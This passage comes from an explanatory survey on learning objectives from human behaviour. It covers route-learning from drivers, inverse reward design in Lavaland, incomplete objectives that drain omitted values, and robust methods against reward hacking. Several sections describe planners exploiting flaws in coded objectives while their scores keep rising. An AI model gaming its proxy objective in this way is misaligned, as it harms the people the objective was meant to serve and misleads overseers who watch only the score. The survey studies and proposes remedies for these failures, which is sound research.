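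The scoring rule made this problem worse. A program that was given the driver's order of zones and otherwise took the quickest path could get within 0.005 of a perfect score. The order of zones therefore accounted for about 93% of the difference between the quickest tour and the driver's, and the order of stops within zones for 7%. Yet a driver's knowledge of parking, awkward turns and which neighbours to serve together would probably show up mostly within zones. A team could score very well by learning the order of zones, the pattern most likely to have come from Amazon's software.

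Imitating drivers also gave the teams a reason to ignore the delivery time windows that some customers had requested. Based on estimated travel and service times, the drivers missed 647 windows on the 1,107 routes, although some may have been quicker than estimated. Cook and colleagues' program could meet every window, but adding this requirement to their best set of rules worsened the score from about 0.020 to 0.021, so they left it out. If a company used the competition's score as its coded objective, its planner would copy the drivers' late deliveries.

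*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the competition for leaving out the total cost of a route, and proposes weighing cost against similarity to drivers' routes. Finishing each zone before starting the next adds only 3.5% to the driving time of the quickest tour and removes almost a third of its difference from the drivers' tours. Someone still has to decide how much extra driving time to accept for a closer match, and that depends on whether the drivers had good reasons for their routes.

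### Whether departures saved time

Some companies have recorded both the planned and the actual order of stops. *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery*, in Supply Chain Management Review, reports that three out of four deliveries by a large soft drinks company over a year did not follow the planned sequence. Li and Phillips studied the company's routes in Mexico and the US and found that drivers with more customers to visit were more likely to leave the plan, and to add distance by doing so. This could be because long routes are harder to plan in one's head, or because they give drivers more opportunities to use local knowledge.

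Konovalenko and Iversen (2024), in *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset*, published planned and actual route sequences from a logistics company in two countries. Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen (2025), in *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning*, used more than 20,000 past routes to predict when drivers would depart from the plan, and improved accuracy by 19% over existing methods. Such predictions can help a company estimate arrival times, but they do not show whether the departures were wise, because drivers can deviate predictably out of bad habit as well as good local knowledge.

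Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, tried to measure the time lost or saved on 54,390 routes in Shanghai, each with 3 to 19 stops. They trained a model on recorded deliveries to predict the time between any two stops, then computed the quickest order. Couriers chose the computed next stop 47% of the time. The median courier's route was predicted to take 54% longer than the quickest computed order, and only 6.2% of routes were predicted to be at least as quick. The researchers did not know which navigation tools the couriers had, so many couriers may have been planning their own routes rather than rejecting a computed one.

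The couriers seemed to favour whichever stop was closest, which Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul call a preference for "quick wins". They estimate that a nearby stop became more attractive than the computed one when the computed one was about 37% further away in both distance and time. Distance influenced the couriers more than time did. The researchers accept that the preference could be rational, since traffic may change before the courier makes a longer trip, but conclude that it usually did harm.

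Experience made little difference to the typical route. Couriers who had worked for more than 11 days had a median excess of 54%, compared with 55% for newer ones. The mean excess differed much more, at 83% and 125%, because newer couriers had more very slow routes. Eleven days is a short time, so the study provides little evidence about what a courier might know after several years.

The estimate of lost time is probably too high. When a computer picks the lowest of many imprecise estimates, it tends to pick one that is too low. Suppose a courier has ten possible routes that would all take 60 minutes, and the estimates are typically off by about ten minutes in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 45 minutes, so a courier who takes any of the routes will seem to have wasted 15 minutes. The effect in Shanghai may have been weaker, because estimates for neighbouring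 streets probably err in the same direction. But it would tend to grow with the number of possible routes, and the measured loss was larger on long routes (a median of 80%) than on short ones (29%), although real difficulty in planning would produce the same pattern.

Couriers typically took 51% longer than predicted on the routes they drove. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that the couriers' knowledge of traffic was no better than the model's estimates. However, nobody drove the computed routes, which might have overrun by even more. The data also left out details about the parcels and customers, so a detour to reach someone before they left for work would count as a mistake.

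The researchers suggest showing couriers only two or three possible next stops at a time, including the computed one. This might prevent the worst choices while leaving couriers some control, but it could also hide a stop that a courier had good reason to visit first. A company could learn more by having couriers follow the computed order on randomly chosen days, then comparing shift lengths and the number of failed deliveries with those on other days.

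### Commuters and the quickest road

Unlike delivery drivers, motorists commuting to work have no route planned by an employer. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) used in-car GPS devices to record 25,157 trips by 143 drivers in the Minneapolis–St Paul area for up to 13 weeks. They estimated speeds from the same cars to compare each trip with the quickest route at that time of day.

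Only 34% of the trips in Zhu and Levinson's study exactly followed the quickest route. Short trips often have only one sensible route, and the share was lower, at 13.5%, among the 6,059 commutes. A later study, *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, found an exact match for about 28% of trips. But half of the trips in the earlier study took less than 30 seconds longer than the quickest route would have, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer. Five minutes is about a fifth of the area's average commute, so a driver who loses that much every day may have a reason, or may never have tried the quicker route.

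Some of the lost time may be an artefact of how the researchers measured it. They averaged speeds over several weeks, so a driver who avoided a jam on a particular day could seem to have taken a slow road. They also counted a trip with a stop of less than five minutes as a single trip, so a parent who made a detour to drop a child at school could look like a commuter who chose a needlessly slow route.

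Zhu and Levinson also tested which rules could reproduce people's routes from home to work, counting an overlap of 80% as a match. The quickest route in normal traffic matched 16% of the observed routes, while the quickest route on empty roads matched 23%. People may have underestimated the traffic, or found a good route on a quiet day and kept using it, which would be ignorance or habit rather than a preference. However, the later study found a 28% match whether it assumed empty roads or real traffic.

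Five rules based on time, distance and road type together reproduced 37% of the routes. Random errors in perceived travel times reproduced up to 63%, but this doesn't show that mistakes explain more than preferences do, because the random method had 192 attempts at each journey and the rules had five. With 12 attempts, the random method reproduced at most 31%. The rules' better result with fewer attempts suggests that at least some of the departures were systematic.

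### How Google learned road costs from trips

Researchers at Google used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what travellers care about, without having to guess the rules first. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, describe a method with six main steps:

1. Represent the world's roads as a Markov decision process with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn, and each move has a cost.
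2. Start with a formula that adds hand-tuned penalties, for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads, to the predicted travel time.
3. For each recorded trip, calculate how likely a traveller with these costs would be to use each segment. The most accurate version treats the next ten moves as uncertain, with cheaper routes more likely, and assumes that the traveller takes the cheapest route after that.
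4. Compare this prediction with the real trip. Adjust the formula to lower the cost of segments that travellers used more than predicted, and raise the cost of those they used less.
5. Repeat this over 110 million trips, with a separate model for each region.
6. Store the final costs, and use an ordinary search to find the cheapest route when someone asks for directions.

For example, suppose two routes between the same places cost 10 and 11. If a route's probability is proportional to e^(−cost), the model predicts that 73% of travellers will take the first. If only 40% actually take it, the method corrects the prediction by changing the costs until the second route is cheaper by about 0.4. But the planner then recommends the second route to everyone, including the 40% who would have taken the first. Some of them may not know about the second route, and others may dislike its narrow lanes.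 Barnes and colleagues suggest tailoring the costs to individuals as a future improvement.

The method was tested on later trips that had not been used for training, and a recommended route counted as correct only if it matched the whole trip. For driving worldwide, the quickest route matched 38.9% of trips, the hand-tuned formula 42.8% and the learned method 49.6%. For motorcycles and scooters, tested in a smaller set of cities, the share rose from 44.8% with the hand-tuned formula to 55.6% with the learned method. The widely cited improvement of 16–24% refers to these two relative gains over the hand-tuned formula. It measures how often recommendations matched past trips, so it does not show that people arrived sooner or liked their routes better.

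The learned cost of a road segment combined the output of a small neural network, which used features such as travel time, distance and road surface, with a separate adjustment for each segment. In tests on nine cities, the network raised the share of car trips that matched the computed route from 42.7% to 46.3%, and the adjustments raised it to 50.3%. More than half of the gain therefore came from the adjustments, which have no stated reason.

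Some of these adjustments corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. Travellers kept using the road, so the method cancelled the penalty and the planner stopped sending people on a long, narrow detour. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open to cars although posts blocked it, and the method learned to avoid it. The travellers in both cities had revealed errors in the planner's model of the world rather than unusual preferences.

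A planner can use such a correction without knowing the reason for it, until circumstances change. The method also learned to favour a road in Syracuse that is occasionally closed. A person who knew about the closures could check before setting off, but the learned adjustment stays the same whether or not the road is open.

### Copying habits along with knowledge

The Google trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, so many of these people were probably following a route Google Maps had suggested. The method treats accepting a suggestion as evidence of what the traveller prefers. This could be as misleading here as with the pilots in the storm experiment, and the planner may therefore relearn part of its old objective.

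Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths. They acknowledge that the model will still learn some penalties that do not reflect people's true preferences. Such filters remove strange trips but leave common mistakes. If most local drivers still avoid a junction that was dangerous before the council rebuilt it, a planner trained on their trips would send newcomers the long way round too. The newcomers' trips would then look like further evidence that people dislike the junction. Amazon's quality ratings are a stricter filter, but each rating covers a whole day's route, so a driver can earn a good one despite several bad habits.

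People who watch a driver's route can also misread it. In interviews for *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a food courier explained that a detour around congestion appears on the customer's phone only as a "bent line". One customer thought that couriers were "always trying to game the system" by picking up unauthorised orders on the way. Each explanation may be true of some trips. The customer also knows whether the food arrived cold, so an algorithm that learns from the line alone has even less information.

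Other work provides evidence that people depart from computed plans for both good and bad reasons. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a study by Sun and colleagues of warehouse workers who rejected the box sizes that an algorithm recommended. Some recommendations were impossible to carry out because the algorithm lacked information, while others would have worked but required more effort. An algorithm that copied the workers would have stopped making the impossible recommendations, but it would also have stopped making the workable ones, which would have been a mistake if the company was right to want the extra effort.

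Changes in the surroundings can help to separate a habit from a response to present conditions. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul give the example of a courier who avoids streets near schools in the morning because of congestion. This courier should start using those streets during the school holidays, while one acting from habit would probably keep avoiding them. A delivery company could look for this difference in its existing records. However, it could not tell from them whether the courier had been avoiding traffic or children crossing the road, since both disappear in the holidays. A planner would need that information if the traffic cleared during term.

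## Robots that treat the coded reward as evidence

A planner that learns from drivers treats their routes as evidence of what they want. A coded objective can also serve as evidence, because a person wrote it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its coded objective, or reward, as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

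"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. Her formula rewards the robot for reaching its destination quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. Once deployed, the robot comes to lava, which Alice never considered. If the formula has a separate factor for lava, its weight is zero or some arbitrary starting value, so the robot may be penalised less for crossing lava than for crossing dirt. If the formula relies on a classifier that can output only "grass", "dirt" or "target", the lava gets one of those labels. In either case, a robot that optimises the formula as written may drive into the lava, and its score will give no sign of a problem.

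### What a formula reveals about its author

The method assumes that a designer is likely to choose a formula that produces good behaviour in the world she has in mind, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the training environment. The robot works backwards from the formula to the weights she might really hold:

probability of w ∝ (prior probability of w) × e^(β × w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

Here w is a candidate set of true weights, and φ lists the factor totals, such as squares of grass crossed, that the robot accumulates in the training environment when it follows the coded objective. w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were correct. β measures how reliably designers choose good formulas. Z(w) sums the same exponential term over every formula the designer could have written, which stops a candidate from gaining probability just by giving every behaviour a high score.

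Suppose the training environment offers two routes to the target, one across ten squares of dirt and the other across six squares of grass. Alice's formula subtracts 1 point per square of dirt and 3 per square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route and loses 10 points instead of 18. Two candidates for what she really wants match her formula on dirt and grass, but the first subtracts nothing for lava and the second subtracts 100 points per square. Since the training environment has no lava, each route has the same penalty under both candidates, and Alice's formula is an equally sensible choice under either. A robot that gives each candidate a 50% probability before seeing the formula will therefore still do so afterward.

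The formula does provide evidence about grass. A third candidate might give grass a penalty of 1 point, the same as dirt. The total penalty for the grass route would then be only 6 points, and Alice's formula would have sent the robot the wrong way. If β is 0.5 and she could have written only two formulas, one for each route, the chance of her writing the one she did is 98% under each of the first two candidates and 12% under the third. If the three candidates start out equally likely, their probabilities become 47%, 47% and 6%. The robot can be fairly confident that Alice dislikes grass, but it has learned nothing about lava.

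This reasoning works less well for a factor that was already present during training. Suppose the training environment had also contained mud, and Alice watched the robot drive through it and left the formula unchanged. The method would count this as evidence that she doesn't mind mud, though she may only have been checking how long the trip took. Passengers' comfort and the distance a drone flies come up in nearly every test, so the method would treat their absence from a formula as evidence that the designer thought them unimportant. Inverse reward design is therefore better suited to unfamiliar situations than to preferences that people have never stated.

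### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The robot still has to choose a route when its candidates disagree. Suppose it can reach a new target by crossing four squares of dirt and two of lava, or by a detour across 12 squares of dirt. Leaving aside the unlikely third candidate, the scores are:

| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 100 a square | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −4 | −204 | −204 |
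| Detour | −12 | −12 | −12 |

A literal planner whose formula gives lava a weight of zero takes the lava route, for a reward of −4. A planner that maximises the worst-case reward takes the detour. A planner that maximises the average reward also takes the detour if the harmless and harmful candidates are equally likely, because the lava route then averages −104. If the harmful candidate had a probability of only 2%, the lava route would average −8 and the averaging planner would cross the lava. The worst-case planner would still take the detour, because it ignores how likely each candidate is.

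In practice, the robot can't check every candidate, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample from the probability distribution and plan for the worst candidate in it. A candidate with a 2% probability would be missing from 36% of samples of 50, and a robot using one of those samples would drive into the lava.

The researchers tried finding the worst candidate reward function for the whole route and finding it separately for each step. The step-by-step method is more pessimistic, because it can combine one candidate's penalty for lava with another's penalty for grass. It was also substantially more robust, because each kind of terrain needs only one sampled candidate that penalises it. The whole-route method needs a single candidate that captures the worst case for every terrain.

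Worst-case planning also depends on the reference point for scoring routes. If the designer measures every route relative to one route, that route scores zero under all candidates, and the robot will choose it by default unless another route beats it under all of them. Measuring from the starting position inclines the robot to stay put when it is very uncertain, while measuring from its behaviour in the training environment makes it prefer routes like the ones it took there. Measuring from training behaviour performed best in the researchers' trials, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

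Unfamiliar things aren't always bad, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". If the strange squares in the example were paved road, the robot would waste at least eight points on every trip until someone corrected it. With the lava penalty at 100, it would accept a detour of up to 203 squares to avoid two squares that had a 98% chance of being harmless. Few people have a risk tolerance that low, and nobody deliberately chose it for the robot.

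### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. For both the method and a literal planner, they measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

Two versions gave the robot direct indicators of terrain. In the first, one indicator was for lava, which never appeared in training. The second imitated reward hacking, in which a program scores well by exploiting a flaw in its formula. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. A formula that relied on the wrong sensor would send a literal planner to the lava. The robot using inverse reward design treated a formula that relied on the other sensor as equally plausible,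 so it headed for a target that both sensors identified as one.

The other two versions were more realistic, because the robot had no indicator for lava and received only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The designer's formula gave 1 point for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the measurements to these values, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, and in the other they trained a classifier and scored its labels.

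In all four versions, robots using the method entered lava less often than the literal planner. They did about as well with the weighted sum as with direct indicators. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

The experiment demonstrates the mechanism well, but it does not show the method's main drawback. New terrain was always dangerous, so caution could only help, and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score on the researchers' measure. The "designer" was a program that chose formulas at random in the first two versions, so the experiment did not test whether real designers make the kinds of mistake the method assumes.

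### Missing measurements and too many candidates

With this method, a robot can be uncertain only about factors that it measures in some form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Lavaland recorded each terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three colours would come close to the true objective. Similarly, no set of weights on the route planner's factors in the storm experiment could represent the concern that two storms might merge, so a worst-case planner could also have chosen a route through the gap.

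More evidence can help if the right measurements exist. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that a designer write a separate formula for each of several environments, and that the robot combine these formulas as separate observations. Including an environment with lava would break the tie between Alice's two candidates. The robot could also ask her, as Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Active Inverse Reward Design*.

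Calculating the probabilities takes a lot of computation because Z(w) covers every formula the designer might have written, and each one requires the robot to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a sample of formulas. The other treats the coded objective as if it were β expert demonstrations and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation needed during operation by fixing one set of weights beforehand. The robot learned from real demonstrations instead of a coded objective, and considered a limited set of values for each weight. If the demonstrations left a terrain's weight too uncertain, the robot assigned it the lowest value in the set, and otherwise it used the average. In a simulated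 village, it avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three tests and spent less time on it than the alternatives did in all three.

Fixing the weights makes the robot's decisions easier to trace, but the number of combinations to check beforehand still grows quickly. Five possible values for each of four terrains give 625 combinations, and ten values for each of ten factors give ten billion. The rule also makes the robot equally cautious about all new terrain, whether it is a road or a swamp.

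### How an objective drains what it omits

Lava is harmful only if the robot happens to come across it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a more systematic problem, in which optimising some of the things a person values uses up the others. Their model makes these main assumptions:

- The person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
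- Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- The coded objective covers only some of the attributes and always rewards more of them.
- The robot keeps improving its score until it reaches the best possible one, or without end if there is no best.

The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective.

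Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of these four amounts can fall below zero, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers code only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The starting amounts below are invented.

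| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Coded score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete objective does some good at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce while diversity and well-being are plentiful. Total value peaks midway and then falls, but the coded score keeps rising, so someone who monitored only that score would see steady progress. The last 0.14-point gain in the score comes with a loss of two points of diversity and well-being.

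The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with a few technical conditions, ensure this. Second, an omitted attribute can become bad enough before reaching its minimum. If both hold, any fixed objective that omits even one attribute will eventually push total value below any given level. In the table, the damage stops at 14.14 because nothing can fall below zero.

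Real planners don't always meet these assumptions. A planner that minimises flying time usually keeps distance down too, even if the objective omits distance, because a longer route rarely saves time. Many planners also stop well before the best possible score or have little control over the world. The theorem is most worrying when sacrificing an omitted factor can raise the score, as when a drone saves minutes by flying through danger, and the planner is very good at finding such trade-offs.

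Including a factor in the coded objective doesn't fully protect it either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant program that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. For some ways of trading off the two, its best plan sacrifices satisfaction completely. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the coded objective correctly values the final goal but also gives a reward one-twentieth as large for an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the program must wait a long time for its next reward, so it earns more by staying at the intermediate step indefinitely.

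### Freezing the rest or changing the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its current level. Any improvement in the coded score is then a real improvement, provided the formula values the listed attributes correctly. But a robot can't easily preserve things that nobody has told it about. Researchers have tried to get round this by limiting how much the robot changes the world overall, though this could also prevent useful changes.

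The other remedy is for a person to update the objective regularly. Each update should list the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resources. In the table, a small amount of resources spent on revenue at the start is worth seven times as much as the same amount spent on diversity, so the designers' choice is right at first. By the midway point all four attributes are equally worthwhile, and the person should stop the robot. If it is still running by the "later" row, the person should switch the objective to diversity and well-being.

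This remedy is certain to raise total value only if the robot works slowly enough for the person to react and does not waste resources. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the next review. Against the worst such robot, the person can do no better than switch it off immediately, which yields no gain.

Combining the remedies works better still, because the process eventually reaches the best feasible state if the person lists only the most and least worthwhile attributes at each review and the robot freezes the others. This requires a robot that can freeze attributes and a person who can judge all of them. The drone operators who changed their planner's objective every minute or two were trying something similar, but they had written orders specifying what mattered. An operator who hasn't noticed that a factor is deteriorating has no reason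 to list it.

### Uncertainty about a person's corrections

A person can also change an objective indirectly, by correcting the robot's behaviour. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, consider a robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a table. If the two are next to each other and someone pushes the arm away from the laptop, the new path also avoids the table. A robot that keeps only its single best estimate of the person's preferences would conclude that it should avoid both, even though the person may have been happy for it to cross the table.

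Their solution uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. After each correction, the robot updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + K × (factor totals on the corrected path − factor totals on the robot's path)

The earlier method used a fixed number in place of K. The filter recalculates K each time, so the robot makes larger changes to the weights it is less sure about, and it also tracks its uncertainty about each one. When the corrections stop, the robot compares its best estimate with versions whose weights are one standard deviation higher or lower, then plans for the worst of these.

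Suppose the robot estimates the penalty for crossing the table at 1 point, give or take 3, and going round loses 2 points. Its best estimate favors crossing, but a cautious robot goes round because the penalty could be as high as 4. If more corrections narrowed the uncertainty to half a point, the worst penalty would be 1.5 and the cautious robot would cross too. This robot becomes less cautious as it learns, whereas the one in Lavaland stayed cautious as long as the designer said nothing more.

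Losey and O'Malley tested the learning method in simulation, using 48 arrangements of the starting point, laptop and table. The simulated person corrected only the worst point on each path, which violated the filter's assumption that errors are random. The robot still learned faster than one using the earlier method, especially when it could choose arrangements that would reduce its uncertainty. But the simulated person always moved the path towards fixed preferences, while a real person might overlook the table.

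The filter handles that kind of oversight poorly because its uncertainty after a correction doesn't depend on what the correction was. If a person sees a path across the table and doesn't correct it, the robot's estimate stays the same but its confidence grows, whether the person approved of the path or never considered the table. In the storm experiment, each time a pilot accepted the computer's tight route, a robot using this filter would have become more certain that safety margin didn't matter.

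### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Recent work has applied worst-case planning to larger problems. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from an existing way of doing the task, called the reference policy. They assume that the coded and true objectives have a correlation of r over the situations this policy meets, then plan for the worst true objective consistent with that assumption. If the new policy visits only such situations, its true improvement over the old one is at least:

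r × (gain in coded score) − √(1 − r²) × (departure from the reference policy)

The gain is in standard deviations, and the departure is a statistical measure of how differently the new policy behaves from the reference policy. If a new policy has a gain of 2 and a departure of 1.5, and r is 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is about 1.15, so the change is worth making. If r is 0.4, the guaranteed improvement falls to about −0.57, and a planner that optimizes for the worst case will stay closer to the reference policy. The true score could be arbitrarily bad in states the reference policy never visits, so this method also avoids lava.

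Liu and colleagues tested the method on five problems, including the simulated epidemic and motorway traffic that Pan and colleagues had used. It had better worst-case scores than an earlier method that also limits departures from the reference policy, and its true scores remained competitive. The worst-case result is less surprising, since the method maximises the worst-case score.

A second version assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of known factors, which rules out some far-fetched possibilities and reduces the planner's excessive caution. It did best on worst-case tests that used those factors, but did less well when the tests included factors missing from the coded objective, such as the political damage from restrictions in the epidemic.

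Both versions need a value for r, which nobody can measure because it is a correlation with an unknown objective. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for controlling blood glucose. The program for detecting unfamiliar situations found none in the epidemic and glucose problems. There may have been none, or the program may have missed rare events, in which case the planner would get no warning of them.

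In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a more general argument for restraining a planner. They study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, and prove that a highly capable agent needs a minimum amount of information about the true objective to be safe. This minimum grows as individual outcomes become harder to bring about, because the designer must then identify many safe alternatives. For an AI program that runs a company's software, they estimate that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, with perhaps terabytes of data for each.

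That estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose true scores run from 0 to 1, an acceptable score is at least 0.5, a capable agent with an unrelated objective would score about 0.01, and each outcome is achievable in one world in a million. The theorem then requires about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The basic version also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas a single penalty for lava covers every route that crosses it. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be very large, but their version assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about another.

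They also prove that a limited agent can improve on the starting point with very little information about the true objective, if the designer chooses the formula well and restricts the agent enough. Similarly, total value in the recommender example was highest when the system was only partly optimised. Designers can impose such a limit by stopping training early or penalising departures from earlier behaviour. To find the right limit, they still need some way to tell when further optimisation has started to do harm.

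Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the coded score and add a correction learned from people's comparisons of the planner's behaviour with a reference policy. When a person's choice agrees with the coded ranking, the method tries to leave the scores unchanged. When it disagrees, the method mainly lowers the score of the rejected behaviour, because coded objectives often go wrong by overrating something. The researchers criticise inverse reward design for assuming that the coded objective already works nearly perfectly in training, and they doubt that most people could supply the prior probabilities that Bayesian methods require.

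In the drone example at the start, the operator chose plan B over plan A, which had the higher score. This method would lower A's score until it fell below B's, without needing to establish whether the operator objected to the risk or the distance. The correction might then penalise the wrong feature, and only further comparisons would reveal the mistake.

On four simulated problems, the method matched or beat every alternative and needed far fewer comparisons than learning an objective from scratch. However, the comparisons came from a program that used the true objective with some random error, so they didn't reflect the habits or oversights of real people. In the glucose problem, optimising the repaired objective for longer than during the repairs eventually made the simulated patient's results worse.

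## Planning from a partly stated request

A planner that is unsure what someone wants can involve the person before it commits to a plan, instead of planning for the worst as the robot in Lavaland did. It might offer several plans to choose from, ask questions first, or show a plan and let the person revise the request before it searches again. The first approach relies on the person to recognise a good plan, the second on accurate answers, and the third on the person's reactions to show what should change.

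### Offering plans that differ

In 2012, Nguyen, Do and colleagues, in *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, studied how a planner should choose the plans it offers. They began with a planner that knows nothing about the person's preferences. Each plan takes time to compute and nobody wants to read hundreds of them, so the planner should offer a handful that differ as much as possible. The simplest measure of difference compares the plans' actions:

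distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans ÷ number of actions in either plan)

If one plan uses actions a, b and c and another uses a, b and d, they share two of four distinct actions, so the distance between them is 0.5. Other measures compare the situations the plans pass through, or how one action makes a later one possible.

The argument for variety is that very different plans are less likely to seem equally good to the person. Suppose two of five plans are tied for best, two are tied for second and one is last. A random pair of equally good plans has a 50% chance of including a best one, while a random pair of unequally good plans has a 75% chance.

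Planners can produce varied plans fairly easily. On one large truck-driving problem, a modified planner found 20 plans within a five-minute limit, all differing from one another by at least 0.4. But variety helps only if differences in actions reflect differences the person cares about. A planner could offer a drone operator six routes over different valleys, each with a 15% chance of losing the drone. The set would look varied, but an operator who wanted the drone back would have no good choice.

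### Choosing a set when the weights are unknown

A planner can do better if it knows which factors matter but not how much. Suppose a traveller cares about time and cost, and w is the unknown weight on time:

score of a plan = w × time + (1 − w) × cost

Lower scores are better. The planner treats w as a random number between 0 and 1, and assumes that the traveller will pick whichever plan in the set scores best at their own w. The integrated convex preference measure is the average score that results:

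ICP of a set = ∫₀¹ h(w) × (lowest score in the set at w) dw

Here h(w) is the probability density of w, so likely weights count for more. Nguyen and colleagues give an example whose best set contains these three plans (the names are added here):

| Plan | Time | Cost | Best when w is | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 25 | above 0.77 | 23% |
| Middle | 7 | 15 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 10% |
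| Cheap | 12 | 5 | below 0.67 | 67% |

If all weights are equally likely, the cheap plan alone has an ICP of 8.5. Adding the fast plan lowers it to 7.36, and adding the middle plan lowers it only slightly more, to 7.32. A planner that could show only two plans should therefore leave out the middle one, even though one traveller in ten would prefer it.

The example also includes a plan with a time of 10 and a cost of 12. It is on the Pareto front, but no value of w makes it the best, so adding it to the set would not change the ICP, and the planner may leave it out. Yet a traveller who had to arrive within ten hours and otherwise wanted to save money would choose it over all the others. Offering a set therefore doesn't remove the weakness of weighted sums shown by the three drone routes at the start.

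Building a set of plans by sampling several weights and finding the best plan for each may waste many of the searches. In the example, every weight below 0.67 leads to the same cheap plan. Nguyen and colleagues instead sampled three weights, then searched for further plans that would lower the ICP of the whole set, stopping at ten plans or ten minutes.

With all weights equally likely, this method produced a better set on 57 of 60 benchmark problems than a planner that aimed only for variety. It beat sampling alone on only 37 of the 60, so knowing the relevant factors seems to have helped more than the cleverer search did. Both comparisons used the ICP to judge the sets, so they show that the search works as intended, but not that travellers would find a plan they liked.

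### Mixing speed, stealth and safety

When there are too many plans to list, people need a way to browse them. Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, built controls for choosing a robot's route across a map with obstacles and enemies. The routes differed in how well they met three goals, "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely", each with its own colour. Users mixed dabs of colour in one version, moved three sliders whose values always added up to 100 in another, and pointed to a spot in a coloured triangle in a third. The program then highlighted the route whose scores came closest to the requested balance.

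Changing the weights in the drone experiments started a new search, so people had to wait to see the effect. Here the planner had already computed the routes on the Pareto front, so moving a slider showed a different one immediately. A fourth version let users draw their own route and compared it with the best and worst available routes on each goal. Only this version let users express a reason that was missing from the program, such as wanting to stay near a road.

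Twenty-four people, nearly all students, used the controls to find routes that suited specified missions. Shaikh and Goodrich conclude that people can use the palette-style controls to express what they want without an unacceptable workload. As in the experiment with four unmanned vehicles, though, participants were passing on priorities the researchers had given them.

The scale behind the controls could also mislead people. For each goal, the program gives the worst available route a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. If the routes on one map range from 100 to 103 metres, those three metres count as much as the full difference in danger between the safest and most dangerous routes. So the same slider setting can represent very different trade-offs on different maps.

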